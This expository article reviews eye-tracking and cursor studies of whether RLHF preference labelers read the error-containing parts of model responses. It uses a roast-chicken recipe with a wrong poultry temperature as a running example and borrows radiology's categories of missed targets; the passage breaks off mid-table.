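# Do preference labelers look at the parts of a response that contain errors?

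## What a preference labeler does and how the eyes read a page

A preference labeler is a person who compares two responses a language model wrote to the same prompt and records which is better. AI developers collect these choices in large numbers and use them to train later versions of the model. De Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) point out in *Tracing How Annotators Think* that most datasets in the field keep only the choices, with no record of how labelers read the responses. So nobody can tell from the labels whether labelers looked at the part of a response that was wrong.

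Suppose a labeler compares two model responses, each about 150 words long, to a prompt asking how to roast a whole chicken. Response A is more fluent, with clearly ordered steps, a friendly tone, and a tip about resting the meat. Its last sentence says the bird is done when a thermometer in the thigh reads 145°F. The usual American guidance is 145°F for a beef roast but 165°F for poultry, so a cook who follows Response A risks serving live salmonella. The labeler clicks "A is better," even though Response B, which is stiff and repetitive, gives the right temperature.

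The labeler could have arrived at that click in several ways. They may have read half of each response, found A better written and stopped before the thermometer. They may have read all of A without suspecting that "145" was wrong. Or perhaps they thought the number looked low but decided that a clear method mattered more than twenty degrees. In each case the dataset gets the same entry, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as a triple of a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one. The entry doesn't record whether the labeler finished reading, or whether they saw the temperature and chose A anyway.

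The example is typical in length. In the 1,000 comparisons that de Langis and colleagues used, the prompt averaged 84 words, the preferred response 142, and the rejected response 130. They asked people to decide which response was more helpful, to read both carefully, and to "read as normally as possible." People skip many of the words when they read normally.

### From the label to the model

Developers ask raters to compare responses because people find comparing easier than grading. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) observes that a rater may not know whether a response deserves 7.3 or 8.1 but still be confident about which of two responses is more accurate or more concise. However, a comparison cannot directly train a model that writes one response at a time, so developers have to turn the choices into scores.

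That something is the reward model, a second model that takes in a prompt and a response and puts out one number. The usual recipe, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets out, assumes that the chance of a labeler preferring A to B depends only on the gap between the two scores:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores of the two responses. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and the probability rises toward one as A's lead grows. Training adjusts the reward model to make the labelers' choices as probable as possible. Suppose ten labelers judge the chicken pair and seven pick A. For this pair alone, the best-fitting gap is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, in A's favor. The gap is the same whether all seven stopped reading early or all seven saw the temperature and forgave it.

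In the second stage, the language model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and further training makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely (*Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). The labeler has no part in this stage. Responses that no person has read get high scores for whatever features went along with winning the comparisons. If friendly, well-ordered recipes keep winning despite an incorrect number near the end, the reward model has little basis for lowering the score because of that number.

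A reward model computes its score from the entire response, but the labeler whose choice it learns to predict may have taken in only part of it. The label is a single choice, so it doesn't show which sentences influenced the labeler. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* cautions that labelers make their judgments under instructions and time pressure, and that they may reward confidence when the answer is wrong. A labeler could make that mistake by trusting the confident tone or by never reaching the error.

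Human comparisons are only part of the training signal today. *From Approximation to Emergence* lists expert raters, feedback from other AI models and automatic task checkers as further sources of labels. Developers can use a checker when, for example, a response gives a math answer or a program that must pass tests. According to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 8*, preferences are for questions that have no right answer, such as which poem is better or which tone is kinder. The roast chicken example shows that this division is less clean than it sounds, because even though there is no right answer to which recipe is more helpful, a recipe can still give the wrong temperature. No automatic check applies to the open-ended responses that contain such errors, so unless the developer adds some other review, only the labeler is in a position to catch them.

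### How the eyes take in text

When people read, their eyes move along the line in jumps, stopping between them to take in text. Each stop is called a fixation. According to the review *Parafoveal processing in reading* (Schotter, Angele and Rayner, 2011), fixations typically last 200 to 250 milliseconds, and the jumps between them last 20 to 50 milliseconds and carry the eyes forward by seven to nine letters. Readers take in nothing useful during a jump. About 10 to 15 percent of jumps go backward, to text the reader has already passed.

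Readers have to move their eyes because sharp vision spans only the central two degrees of the visual field, which, according to *Predictive modeling of parafoveal information processing during reading*, is room for one short word at ordinary type size and distance. Beyond that, detail falls off quickly. A reader of English still picks up some letter information from the surrounding text, mostly to the right, but *Eye movements when viewing advertisements* puts the whole useful stretch at 18 to 20 characters and notes that readers get nothing from the lines above or below. A labeler whose eyes stop two lines before the end of the chicken recipe therefore gets no information from the sentence about the thermometer, even though it is on the screen.

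Neighboring shapes, as well as distance, can make a letter hard to read. Wu and Wolfe (2019) describe this effect, called crowding, in *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception*. A reader who looks slightly to one side of the letters "DCT" has trouble making out the C, though a lone letter of the same size would be clear. The wrong temperature is vulnerable to crowding because 145 and 165 differ only in the middle digit, which has a neighbor on each side.

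Readers look directly at about 70 percent of words, so by these figures one pass through a 150-word response takes around a hundred fixations and roughly half a minute. Reading two such responses and a prompt of average length takes a minute or slightly more, not counting time spent rereading or thinking.

Readers skip the other 30 percent of words, and word length matters most. *Word Skipping* (Brysbaert and Vitu, 1998) cites skipping rates of about 80 percent for one-letter words, 60 percent for three-letter words, 30 percent for five-letter words and 10 percent for words of seven letters or more. Meaning matters much less. Across the studies Brysbaert and Vitu collected, readers skipped easy words only about 4 percentage points more often than hard ones, and words that the sentence made predictable about 9 points more often than unpredictable ones. The rates hardly changed when the text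 was replaced with rows of the letter z laid out like sentences. Eyes can evidently move across a page in a normal-looking pattern when there is nothing to understand, so we should be careful about treating such a pattern as proof of reading.

Researchers disagree about whether readers have recognized the words they skip. Schotter and colleagues consider it almost impossible to argue that they have not, because most skipped words are either short function words like "to" and "the" or predictable from context, and a reader can identify these while still looking at the word before. Brysbaert and Vitu think the decision to skip usually comes too early for that. They propose that the visual system uses the next word's length and distance to estimate how likely it is to recognize the word in time, and decides whether to skip it based on that estimate. Much larger data support them on this point.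 In *Lexical Processing Strongly Affects Reading Times But Not Skipping During Natural Reading*, Heilbron, van Haren and colleagues (2023) analyzed recordings covering 1.5 million words of passages, articles and a novel. Word length and distance from the previous fixation accounted for 94 percent of the variation in skipping that their models could explain.

Readers can still process a word that they decide early to skip. In *Parafoveal N400 effects reveal that word skipping is associated with deeper lexical processing*, Milligan, Brunet and colleagues (2025) recorded brain activity and eye movements while replacing upcoming words with ones that did not fit. When the sentence had created a strong expectation, the brain responded more strongly to certain misfits only in trials where the reader then skipped the word. This effect disappeared in sentences without a strong expectation, where skipping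 may rest on something coarser than the word's meaning. Readers can also correct a bad guess by going back to the skipped word. Heilbron and colleagues found that they were more likely to do this when the word had been harder to identify from the side.

So skipping usually does little harm, and a labeler who never looks at "the" has missed nothing. Skipping is a bigger problem for a wrong number than the averages suggest, though this is an inference from experiments on words, and numerals may behave somewhat differently. "145" is as short as the words that readers skip more often than not. The sentence leads a reader to expect a number, but not a particular one unless the reader already knows the right temperature for poultry. "Reads 145°F" is also good English, so nothing about it disrupts comprehension and sends the eyes back.

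### Three ways to miss the same number

Researchers who study how radiologists overlook tumors sort the misses by what the eyes did, and the sorting carries over to text. In a search miss, the reader never looked at the error. In a recognition miss, the reader looked at it briefly and did not notice anything wrong. In a decision miss, the reader looked for long enough to notice, and still did not report it. (Where "briefly" ends and "long enough" begins is a matter of convention, and for text an awkward one.)

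People tend to find recognition misses hard to believe. Wu and Wolfe recount an experiment in which 24 radiologists searched a series of lung scans for small, round, white nodules, and the last case contained a picture of a gorilla. Twenty of them did not notice it. Their eyes had rested on the gorilla for about a third of a second on average, longer than a typical fixation in reading, so most of the twenty had probably looked straight at it. A thermometer reading is much less conspicuous than a gorilla, and a labeler who is looking for the more helpful recipe could miss an error in it in the same way.

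Labelers' own reports of where they looked would be weak evidence. Wu and Wolfe describe another test in which people viewed a scene for three seconds and then clicked on twelve places where they thought their eyes had stopped. Their clicks were no more accurate than their guesses about where someone else would have looked. A labeler may therefore sincerely but wrongly report having read the whole response.

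The distinction matters because the remedies differ, and more reading can fix only the search miss. A rule that makes everyone scroll to the end, or spend a minimum time on the page, puts the thermometer sentence in front of labelers who would otherwise have skipped it, but some of them will still look at 145 without noticing the error. A labeler who already looked and saw nothing odd might be helped by a reason to doubt the number, such as a prompt to check every quantity or a reference temperature to compare it with. A labeler who saw the error and judged it minor may need clearer instructions on how much a factual mistake should count. That labeler may also need nothing, since the job is to weigh flaws against merits, and the choice of A may be a considered opinion that the developer dislikes.

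Whether labelers look at errors therefore involves two questions. The first is how much of a response they look at. De Langis and colleagues put it at about 55 percent of the words, on a measure that never comes near 100 percent because readers ordinarily skip some words. The second is what share of the errors they miss were in text they never looked at, which can't be worked out from the first. Suppose 100 people judge the chicken pair and 60 fail to notice the temperature. If 50 of the 60 never reached the last sentence, the developer's main problem is that labelers don't read to the end. If only 10 of them never reached it, getting everyone to read to the end would still leave at least 50 misses. Average coverage could be the same in both cases, because it also depends on how much labelers read of everything else in the two responses. To tell the cases apart, a study needs an error whose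 position is known, a record of where each labeler looked, and some evidence of whether the labeler noticed the error, all from the same trial.

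## What recordings of preference labelers show

Several research groups have recorded where people look or point while they choose between two AI outputs. The labelers left a good deal of text unread, mostly toward the end of a response. None of the groups marked where the errors were, so it is still unknown how many errors labelers miss this way.

### Reading through a cursor

The largest recording of people comparing written responses is PreferRead, the source of the 55 percent figure. De Langis and colleagues drew its 1,000 response pairs at random from conversations that the AI developer Anthropic released in 2022. They recruited 300 people online, paid each three dollars to complete a tutorial and judge ten pairs, and had three people judge each pair.

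The text was blurred except in a small window around the cursor, so labelers read by moving the mouse. Psychologists had used this method mainly on passages of a sentence or two. The program logged when the cursor entered and left each character, and a word counted as covered if the cursor rested on it for at least 160 milliseconds.

By this measure, labelers covered 59 percent of the words in prompts and 55 percent of the words in responses. The uncovered words include short words that readers ordinarily skip and speaker labels, which don't need close reading. The clear window presumably also showed words next to the cursor, so a labeler could read a word that the program counted as uncovered.

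Labelers rarely skipped words at the beginning of a response but skipped more as it went on, especially in the response they rejected. On average, they skipped 21.7 words of the rejected response and 15.6 of the chosen one.

The counts of skipped words are hard to reconcile with the 55 percent coverage. Responses averaged about 136 words, so about 61 were uncovered, roughly three to four times the number skipped. De Langis and colleagues don't define a skipped word separately. The most likely explanation is that the cursor never touched the skipped words, while the uncovered words also include those it crossed in less than 160 milliseconds. If so, labelers never pointed at about 11 percent of the words in chosen responses and 17 percent in rejected ones, and they passed quickly over another 30 percent or so.

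Estimates of search misses from PreferRead depend heavily on which count is used. On the narrow count, the cursor would entirely miss an error placed at random in a chosen response about one time in nine. On the broad count, the error would go uncovered nearly half the time. Errors don't fall at random, so neither figure is a miss rate. The cursor is more likely to stop on a wrong number than on "the," and an error in the last sentence is more likely to be missed than one in the first.

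In 54 percent of trials, labelers returned to a section after leaving it. They returned more often to the response they chose (38 percent of trials) than to the one they rejected (25 percent). Of those who re-read anything, 74 percent finished on the chosen response, which de Langis and colleagues interpret as a last check before submitting. Such a check could catch a wrong temperature if the labeler read the whole response again. But a return visit counted as re-reading after only one second, which is enough time to read about three words at these labelers' average pace.

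The share of words that labelers covered had no visible relation to whether they agreed. Labelers who made the same choice on a pair had covered 58 percent of the words, and those who made different choices had covered 57 percent. De Langis and colleagues conclude that skimming does not necessarily harm label quality, but add that labelers might sometimes overlook relevant information.

The first part of that conclusion relies too much on agreement. Three labelers who all stop before the last sentence of the chicken recipe will probably all choose Response A and agree perfectly. If one of them reads on, knows the right temperature for poultry and switches to Response B, agreement falls even though the labels improve. Labelers tend to skip the same region of a response, so they can easily agree because they all missed the same error. Agreement was also low across the whole dataset. Labelers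 matched the original label 59 percent of the time, and coin flips would match it half the time, so there is little agreement beyond chance for coverage to explain.

Using several labelers may still help with errors in the middle of a response. For pairs of labelers, De Langis and colleagues divided the number of words both dwelt on by the number at least one dwelt on. The result was only 0.16 for labelers who agreed and 0.13 for those who didn't. People reading the same pair of responses evidently dwell on different words, so a second labeler may look at an error that the first passed over. This is less likely at the end of a response, where everyone skips more.

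A labeler may look at an error and still choose the response that contains it. In one example from the paper, a user asked for interesting flavorings to mix into beef patties, and one response digressed to say that mayonnaise is used as a weapon. The labeler's cursor lingered on that phrase, but the labeler chose that response anyway, perhaps because they found it funny or thought the other response was worse.

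The dataset probably understates how much labelers skip in long responses. To reduce the burden on participants, the team excluded items above the 90th percentile in length, and the longest remaining response had 338 words. If labelers skip more toward the end of a response of ordinary length, the excluded items would probably have had the most unread text.

### Workers at their own webcams

Some PreferRead participants complained that the blurred text slowed them down. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) left the text clear and used participants' own webcams to track their eyes. They hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Each worker picked a topic from a list meant to be familiar in name but not in detail, asked a chatbot at least three questions about it, and each time either scored a single response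 or compared two side by side. The website logged which character the worker's eyes and cursor were on about ten times a second. The resulting dataset, IFLLM, contains 1,336 tasks from 59 workers, 695 of which involved comparing two responses.

These workers also focused mostly on the early part of a response. They quickly reached the end of short responses and went back over them, but they lingered near the top of long ones and moved down slowly. Layout also affected where they looked. They focused on the opening words of the right-hand response, but on the end of the first line and the beginnings of the next few lines in the left-hand one.

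The averages combine workers who read very differently. Chang and colleagues grouped the gaze records by shape and found workers who read steadily to the end, workers who read up to a certain point and then turned back, and workers who barely read the response at all. The averages also depend heavily on a few individuals, since 27 workers completed 80 percent of the tasks.

The team's data cleaning may be more revealing than the averages. The team started with 83 workers and set minimums for how much of a worker's recorded gaze fell inside the response boxes and what share of the characters the worker viewed. Thirty-nine workers, nearly half, fell below at least one minimum. The team then read workers' summaries of their conversations and removed 24 people whose summaries were weak or noncommittal.

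Some of the 39 workers out of 83 whose gaze seemed to wander off the text may have been reading, because a poor camera or a badly lit room can give the same result. Still, these were experienced workers who had agreed to have their eyes tracked, and some of them would presumably read less when nobody was watching. The data cleaning also removed the workers who matter most to this question, those who barely looked at the responses. A team that wants to predict preferences has good reason to discard them, but a developer buying labels may be paying them.

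Webcam tracking is too coarse to show whether someone looked at a particular number, which is why De Langis and colleagues rejected it. IFLLM can indicate that a worker never reached the last paragraph, but not whether the worker looked at "145." The cursor doesn't show this in an ordinary interface, either. It followed the eyes closely in medium and long responses, where workers had to move it to the text box to scroll, but the two were only weakly related in short responses.

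The study aimed to predict which response a worker would prefer. Models that used only the text were right about 55 percent of the time, and a model that also used gaze and cursor records reached 64 percent. One informative feature was how far the worker read into a response, since workers were more likely to prefer responses they had read further into. Chang and colleagues explain that people tend to finish responses they like, which fits the heavier skipping of rejected responses in PreferRead. But reading further could also lead workers to prefer a response, because someone who gives up halfway never sees the good advice at the end. Neither study separates the two explanations.

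Reading further into a response didn't make workers like it less, as it should have if they had often found serious flaws late in the response. But workers were unlikely to notice late flaws in these tasks, because the responses came from capable models and, as Chang and colleagues remark, usually contained no errors that would be obvious to someone new to the topic. In a separate test of factual accuracy, the team had workers pick one claim from each response and look it up online. Even then, two workers' ratings of how factual a response was correlated at only 0.15 in one comparison and 0.33 in another. The team didn't record workers' gaze in that test.

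### Short texts and pictures in the laboratory

Laboratory eye trackers are more precise than webcams, but the experiments with them have used very short texts. In *OASST-ETC Dataset*, Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) recorded 24 people as they read two responses to a prompt one after the other, rated each, and then chose between them. The responses averaged 58 words. All the participants had at least a master's degree and could decline prompts on subjects they didn't know.

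Those conditions favor careful reading, but the tracker registered no fixation on 51 percent of the words. Ordinary readers skip about 30 percent. The equipment may account for part of the gap. The tracker took 60 readings a second, and the average first fixation on a word was 340 milliseconds, well above the usual 200 to 250, so the software may have merged or lost some of the shorter ones. Either way, well-educated people in a laboratory can score about as low as PreferRead's 55 percent on a text of 58 words, so that figure doesn't prove that anyone was careless.

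Lopez-Cardona and colleagues also found that people spent slightly more time per word on rejected responses, which seems to contradict the finding that labelers skip more of them. However, "rejected" in this study refers to the label other people had given the response in the original dataset, not to the choice made by the person whose eyes were tracked. People can spend longer on a clumsy or confusing sentence whether or not they go on to reject the response. The rejected responses were also much shorter, and people may read short texts differently from long ones.

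The GREAT dataset has similar limits. In *Eye Movement Features Can Predict Human Preferences on Machine-Generated Texts*, He, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 38 university students, none native speakers of English, read pairs of texts that averaged 65 words and fit on one screen. Adding eye movements to a model that used only the text raised its accuracy in predicting strong preferences from 60 to 64 percent. About 44 percent of the students' eye jumps went backward, compared with 10 to 15 percent in ordinary reading. People may re-read more when they have to judge a text, though reading in a second language and noise in the eye tracker might also contribute. The team left out mathematics and programming, where errors are easiest to prove, so that everyone could follow the texts.

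Neither laboratory study provides much evidence about labelers who stop reading before the end, because a 60-word text takes only about 20 seconds to read at the pace of the students in He's study and requires no scrolling.

People don't read images line by line as they do text, but a study of image pairs helps in interpreting where labelers look at the end of a trial. In *Gaze Patterns Predict Preference and Confidence in Pairwise AI Image Evaluation*, Papadopoulos, Navaneethan and colleagues (2026) recorded 30 people making 1,800 choices between two AI-generated images. For most of each trial, people divided their gaze about evenly. Roughly one second before they pressed the key, their gaze began to shift toward the image they were about to choose, and by the moment of decision they were looking at that image about 80 percent of the time.

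Over the whole trial, people looked at the chosen image only slightly longer than the other, 2.30 seconds against 2.13. A model given only where a person had looked last predicted the choice 76 percent of the time, compared with 68 percent for a model given the other gaze measures. Part of the extra attention to the winner therefore comes when the choice is nearly made, so it isn't proof of careful inspection. The final visits to the chosen response in PreferRead may reflect the same habit of looking last at the option about to be chosen, only more slowly. Papadopoulos and colleagues can't say whether people looked at flaws in the images, because they removed pairs with severe visual defects beforehand and analyzed gaze only at the level of whole images.

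### The missing recording

All five studies relate gaze or cursor movements to preference, agreement or confidence, but none marks where the errors are. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have recorded whether people looked at errors whose locations the researchers knew while choosing between two responses.

The closest recording comes from fact-checking. In *Eyes Show the Way*, Maharaj, Saxena and colleagues (2023) tracked the eyes of five people as they decided whether a claim was faithful to a passage. The 500 claim-passage pairs came from a dataset that plants errors by simple edits, such as swapping a name or adding a negation. Participants first read the claim carefully, sometimes keeping only a number or a proper noun in mind. They then scanned the passage for a sentence with similar wording, read that sentence closely, and gave the others almost no attention.

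This very selective reading makes sense for fact-checking. Maharaj's participants knew that a claim of about 13 words might contain an error, and they had a passage to check it against. But a preference labeler choosing the more helpful chicken recipe has no such passage and hasn't been told to suspect an error. The labeler would probably look less closely at the wrong number than these participants did, so we can't use the participants' gaze to infer where labelers look.

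Even with all that help, the five did not always agree. Their agreement was 0.60, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They had read the short claims thoroughly, so few of their disagreements can have come from never looking at the error, though some may have come from overlooking the sentence that exposed it.

| Recording | People | Task | Typical length | Errors marked? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| de Langis and colleagues | 300 | Choose between two responses | 136 words each | No |
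| Chang and colleagues | 59 | Score one response or compare two | Varies; some need scrolling | No |
| Lopez-Cardona and colleagues | 24 | Rate two responses, then choose | 58 words each | No |
| He and colleagues | 38 | Read two texts, then rate preference | 65 words each | No |
| Papadopoulos and colleagues | 30 | Choose between two images | Images | No |
| Maharaj and colleagues | 5 | Check a claim against a passage | 13-word claim, 92-word passage | Yes, but nobody chooses between responses |

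Other studies address only part of the question. *How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents* (2026) deals with false statements by a model, but it measures brain activity rather than where people look. *EMTeC* (2024), a corpus by Bolliger and colleagues, records eye movements on machine-written texts, but the readers didn't have to choose between them. *AlEYEgnment* (2025), by Bondar, Reich and Jäger, uses gaze as an extra signal in preference training to improve a model's judgments of grammar. It doesn't test whether a labeler inspected an error. *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code* (2024) and *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) track the eyes of programmers whose job is to check code for faults. These programmers are closer to Maharaj's fact-checkers than to preference labelers.

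Existing data could fill part of the gap at little expense. PreferRead is public, and its conversations contain many natural errors. In one, a user asks about egg yolks, and the assistant says that a person eating only egg whites could have "two or three yolks." Fact-checkers could mark such errors in the 2,000 responses and then check whether each labeler's cursor reached them. That would give the first estimate of how often preference labelers never look at an error. It would be less useful for separating recognition misses from decision misses, because PreferRead contains little evidence of what labelers noticed. Labelers picked a reason for each choice from a short list that included "More Accurate," but someone who noticed the error and thought helpfulness mattered more would have picked a different reason.

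### When stopping early makes sense

De Langis and colleagues call the habit of deciding before reading to the end "cognitive economy," and there is a good case for it. A labeler only has to say which response is better. If the first line of one response gets the question wrong, the labeler can already be nearly certain of the answer, and reading another hundred words would waste time. Labelers skip more in rejected responses, as one would expect if they often recognize the worse response early. A developer with a fixed budget might welcome this, since the time saved on easy pairs can go toward more labels.

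This argument assumes that the opening of a response is representative of the rest. A response that begins in a clear and friendly way usually continues that way, so the opening is a good guide to tone and organization, but it is a much poorer guide to factual accuracy. A reader can't tell from the first eight steps of a well-written chicken recipe that the ninth gives a dangerous temperature, and that one number can outweigh everything the labeler liked about the other steps.

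The 15.6 words that labelers skipped in the chosen response are therefore more worrying than the 21.7 they skipped in the rejected one. If a labeler stops reading a response that deserved to lose, the label is still right, but any flaw in the unread end of the chosen response enters the training data as part of a preferred response. Fifteen words is about the length of the sentence that mentions the thermometer, although the skipped words may not all be together. Skipping the end of the chosen response is safe only if the other response is so bad that nothing in the unread part could change the choice.

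Labelers and developers also have different incentives. The PreferRead participants earned three dollars however much they read, so they saved time by stopping early, while a missed error would hurt whoever used the label. Even a sensible and honest labeler might therefore stop sooner than the developer would like.

If labelers stop reading early only to save effort, they should read further when the two responses are close in quality. Nobody has reported that comparison. De Langis and colleagues tested whether labelers re-read more when the two responses were similar in meaning, and found no relation. This is only weak evidence against the effort explanation, because re-reading is not the same as reading to the end, and responses with similar meanings can differ greatly in quality. For example, two chicken recipes that are identical except for the temperature would score as almost the same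 in meaning. In the image study, people did adjust to difficulty, switching between the pictures 0.38 times a second when they had little confidence in their choice and 0.31 times a second when they had a lot.

But labelers can only adjust to difficulty they notice. Someone who has read most of both chicken recipes and finds Response A far better written will think it's an easy pair and stop reading, which would be sensible if the pair really were easy.

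## Deciding when an error counts as inspected

Even if fact-checkers marked every error in PreferRead, researchers would still have to choose a rule for deciding which errors the labelers had inspected. A labeler might look directly at a wrong number, look at the word beside it, or look at the number for only a tenth of a second, and the rule determines which of these count as inspection. Researchers who study missed targets usually start from a 1978 rule from radiology.

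### The 1978 rule

Harold Kundel, Calvin Nodine and Dennis Carmody recorded the eye movements of radiologists searching chest X-ray films for lung nodules, small round shadows that can be an early sign of cancer. They wanted to know whether the radiologists missed nodules because they never looked at them or because they made a mistake after looking.

*A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* (Brunyé, Drew and colleagues, 2019) describes how the team sorted the nodules that readers missed. A miss was a search miss if the reader's eyes never stopped within 2.8 degrees of the nodule, a recognition miss if they stopped there for less than 600 milliseconds, and a decision miss if they stayed longer. About 30 percent were search misses, 25 percent recognition misses and 45 percent decision misses, so readers had looked at roughly seven in ten of the nodules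 they failed to report.

The team took a short look to mean that the reader had not separated the nodule from the background, and a long look to mean that the reader had recognized something but not judged it to be a nodule worth reporting. They inferred both from timing, since a gaze record doesn't show what the reader noticed.

### How close is close enough

Eye-tracking researchers measure distances on a screen as angles at the eye. For someone sitting 60 centimeters away, one degree is about one centimeter, so the 1978 rule gives a circle with a radius of about 3 centimeters around each nodule. The circle is an estimate of the useful field of view, the area around a fixation within which a person can notice a given kind of target.

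The size of the field varies with the target and the image. Wu and Wolfe cite one study that found a radius of 3.5 degrees for faint lung nodules. In another, viewers saw chest films for 300 milliseconds, about as long as one fixation, and detected half as many nodules when the nodules were 5 degrees from where they were looking. People can notice a large target farther from where they are looking than a small one, and the field shrinks when the image is more complex. In *The cognitive and perceptual processes that affect observer performance*, Van De Luecht and Reed (2021) reviewed 25 studies of lung nodules and give a field of 5 degrees for ordinary X-rays and 2.7 degrees for CT scans, where the reader scrolls through a stack of images.

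The studies in that review that state a threshold used anything from 1 to 3 degrees. If those are radii, the largest circle has nine times the area of the smallest. Researchers also disagree about whether the threshold is a radius or a diameter. Van De Luecht and Reed treat 5 degrees as a radius, whereas Williams and Drew (2017), in *Distraction in diagnostic radiology*, describe the customary 5 degrees as a diameter, which gives a quarter of the area. Williams and Drew halved that diameter for their own experiment, in which students with no medical training searched CT scans. They calculated that the students had covered about 40 percent of the lung. The customary circle would have given a higher figure for the same recordings.

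In the CT studies that Van De Luecht and Reed reviewed, readers covered from about 27 to 69 percent of the lung. Some of that variation could come from the size of the circle each team chose, so it may be weak evidence that the readers behaved differently.

One way to defend a radius is to check where people were looking when they found a target. The lower figure, 50 pixels, comes from *Characterizing search, recognition, and decision in the detection of lung nodules* (Rubin, Roos and colleagues, 2015), which counted lung tissue as searched if it was within that distance of the reader's gaze. Of 992 nodules that readers correctly detected, 990 met this criterion. However, people normally look straight at something once they have noticed it, if only to mark it, so a much smaller circle might have captured almost as many detections. The check shows that 50 pixels is wide enough, but not that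 readers can see a nodule 50 pixels away.

Wu and Wolfe conclude that relative coverage is more reliable than absolute coverage. If labelers cover 80 percent of the first half of a response and 50 percent of the second half, a different radius around each fixation would change both numbers, but the second half would very likely still have lower coverage. The comparison fails if the area labelers take in around each fixation differs between conditions. For example, a labeler told to look for wrong numbers may take in less per fixation than one reading for tone, so the same coverage would mean different things for the two.

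Labelers also don't need to inspect every part of a response. Wu and Wolfe give the example of looking for a pepper grinder in a kitchen, where it would be foolish to search the floor. Similarly, a labeler checking a recipe for mistakes can safely ignore "Happy cooking!"

The radiologists' circle is far too big for text. If lines are 6 millimeters apart, a 3-centimeter radius covers five lines above and five below, but readers get nothing useful from even the next line. With that circle, a labeler who stopped reading three lines before the end of the chicken recipe would count as having looked at the thermometer reading. For text, the region should be a strip along one line, perhaps covering the wrong word and the word before it, since readers can sometimes identify a short word just before their eyes reach it.

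A strip that narrow requires accurate equipment. In *Finding lung nodules with and without comparative visual scanning* (1981), Carmody, Nodine and Kundel accepted recordings that were accurate to within one degree. That was good enough for a nodule more than a centimeter wide, but a one-degree error in text spans nearly two lines, so a researcher couldn't be sure which sentence the labeler was reading.

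People can also see something without noticing what is wrong with it. Wu and Wolfe show a clock face with one number out of sequence. A person looking at the center can read any of the numbers but may need several fixations to find the misplaced one. Similarly, a labeler may look near enough to "145" to read it but not compare it with anything.

### How long is long enough

The cut-off between recognition misses and decision misses is harder to defend than the radius. Waite, Grigorian and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of Perceptual Expertise in Radiology*, give cut-offs from 500 to 1,000 milliseconds for different kinds of scan. Williams and Drew (2019), in *What do we know about volumetric medical image interpretation?*, argue that the meaning of a look of about 500 milliseconds depends on the task and the reader's expertise. They cite a study in which experts spent less time on nodules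 than trainees did and had a higher ratio of recognition misses to decision misses. Experts may fail in a different way, or they may decide faster, in which case a fixed cut-off would count some of their decision misses as recognition misses.

Later work by the original team suggests that people can recognize a nodule in much less than 600 milliseconds. Carmody and colleagues showed three viewers a cross marking a spot, then a chest film for between 60 and 480 milliseconds, and asked whether there was a nodule at that spot. Accuracy on nodules rose until the exposure reached 180 milliseconds and then leveled off. After looking straight at the spot for 480 milliseconds, viewers identified all of the most visible nodules but only 53 percent of the least visible. Obvious nodules needed much less time than that, so no single cut-off can suit both obvious and faint ones.

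Williams and Drew describe a laboratory search task in which researchers recorded thousands of trials and set the cut-off from the data, at about a quarter of the value usual in radiology. The data gave little sign of two separate kinds of miss and fit better with a gradual process in which a person collects evidence about an item until there is enough to decide. Wolfe, Hulleman and colleagues (2024), in *In simple but challenging search tasks, most errors are stochastic*, add that people may move on before they have collected enough, and so miss a target they could have identified. On this view, a recognition miss is a judgment the person dropped early, and any line between it and a decision miss is arbitrary.

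Researchers have looked for better evidence of what a reader noticed, for example by having people talk while they work. *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"* (Adamo, Gereke and colleagues, 2021) recounts a study in which radiologists described their search aloud. Classifying misses by what the radiologists said gave a smaller share of decision misses than the dwell cut-off did. But talking also reduced the kind of miss the researchers were studying, perhaps because it made the radiologists more deliberate. A labeler who has to comment on every sentence would probably read differently too.

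Looking back and forth is another clue. Carmody and colleagues recorded four radiologists and counted how often they looked at a nodule, jumped at least 5 degrees away, and returned to it. The radiologists did this for 86 percent of the nodules they looked at but did not report, compared with 19 percent of those they reported with high confidence. In 94 viewings of films with no nodule, they made only 59 such returns anywhere in the image. Carmody and colleagues infer that the radiologists had suspected something and compared it with normal anatomy before dismissing it. Such returns are better evidence of a decision than viewing time alone, although the experiment used only six films with nodules and showed each to every radiologist six times. They would be weaker evidence in text, because readers often reread without suspecting an error.

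A person's eyes may react clearly to something the person hasn't consciously noticed. DiGirolamo, Sorcini and colleagues (2025) found in *Non-Conscious Detection of "Missed" Lung Nodules by Radiologists* that radiologists' eye movements and pupils changed when they looked directly at nodules they failed to recognize. If the same happens with text, a labeler could linger on "145" and truthfully say that nothing seemed wrong.

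A cut-off of 600 milliseconds works especially badly for reading because the size of the region largely determines the result. Readers usually spend about a quarter of a second on a word, so if the region is one word, nearly every miss will count as a recognition miss. If the region is a 15-word sentence, a labeler reading at a normal pace will spend two or three seconds on it, and nearly every miss will count as a decision miss. It would make more sense to compare the time a labeler spends on the error with the time people spend on the same spot in a correct version, such as a recipe that says 165°F. Extra time would at least suggest that the labeler had reacted to the error.

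For preference labeling, the most defensible approach is to separate search misses from other misses, and to subdivide the others only when there is further evidence, such as a comment from the labeler. Radiologists often group the categories differently. Wolfe and colleagues group search and recognition misses as perceptual errors, because in both cases the person can readily identify the target once someone points it out. That grouping is useful for determining whether a radiologist lacked knowledge, but less useful for deciding whether labelers need to read more, because it combines people who never reached the error with people who looked straight at it.

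### What region to draw around an error in text

Unlike a nodule, many errors in text are not in one place. The table gives an example of each main kind of error, using a chicken recipe.

| Error | Example | Region | Must the labeler look there? | Could looking be enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong word | "Let the meat roast for 15 minutes before carving" (should be "rest") | The word and the one before it | Almost always | Yes, if the labeler takes in the sentence |
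| Wrong number | "The thigh reads 145°F" | The number and the word before it | Yes | Only if the labeler knows the right number |
| Contradiction | "Roast uncovered" in step 2, "remove the foil" in step 8 | Both phrases | Yes, at both | Only if the labeler remembers one while reading the other |
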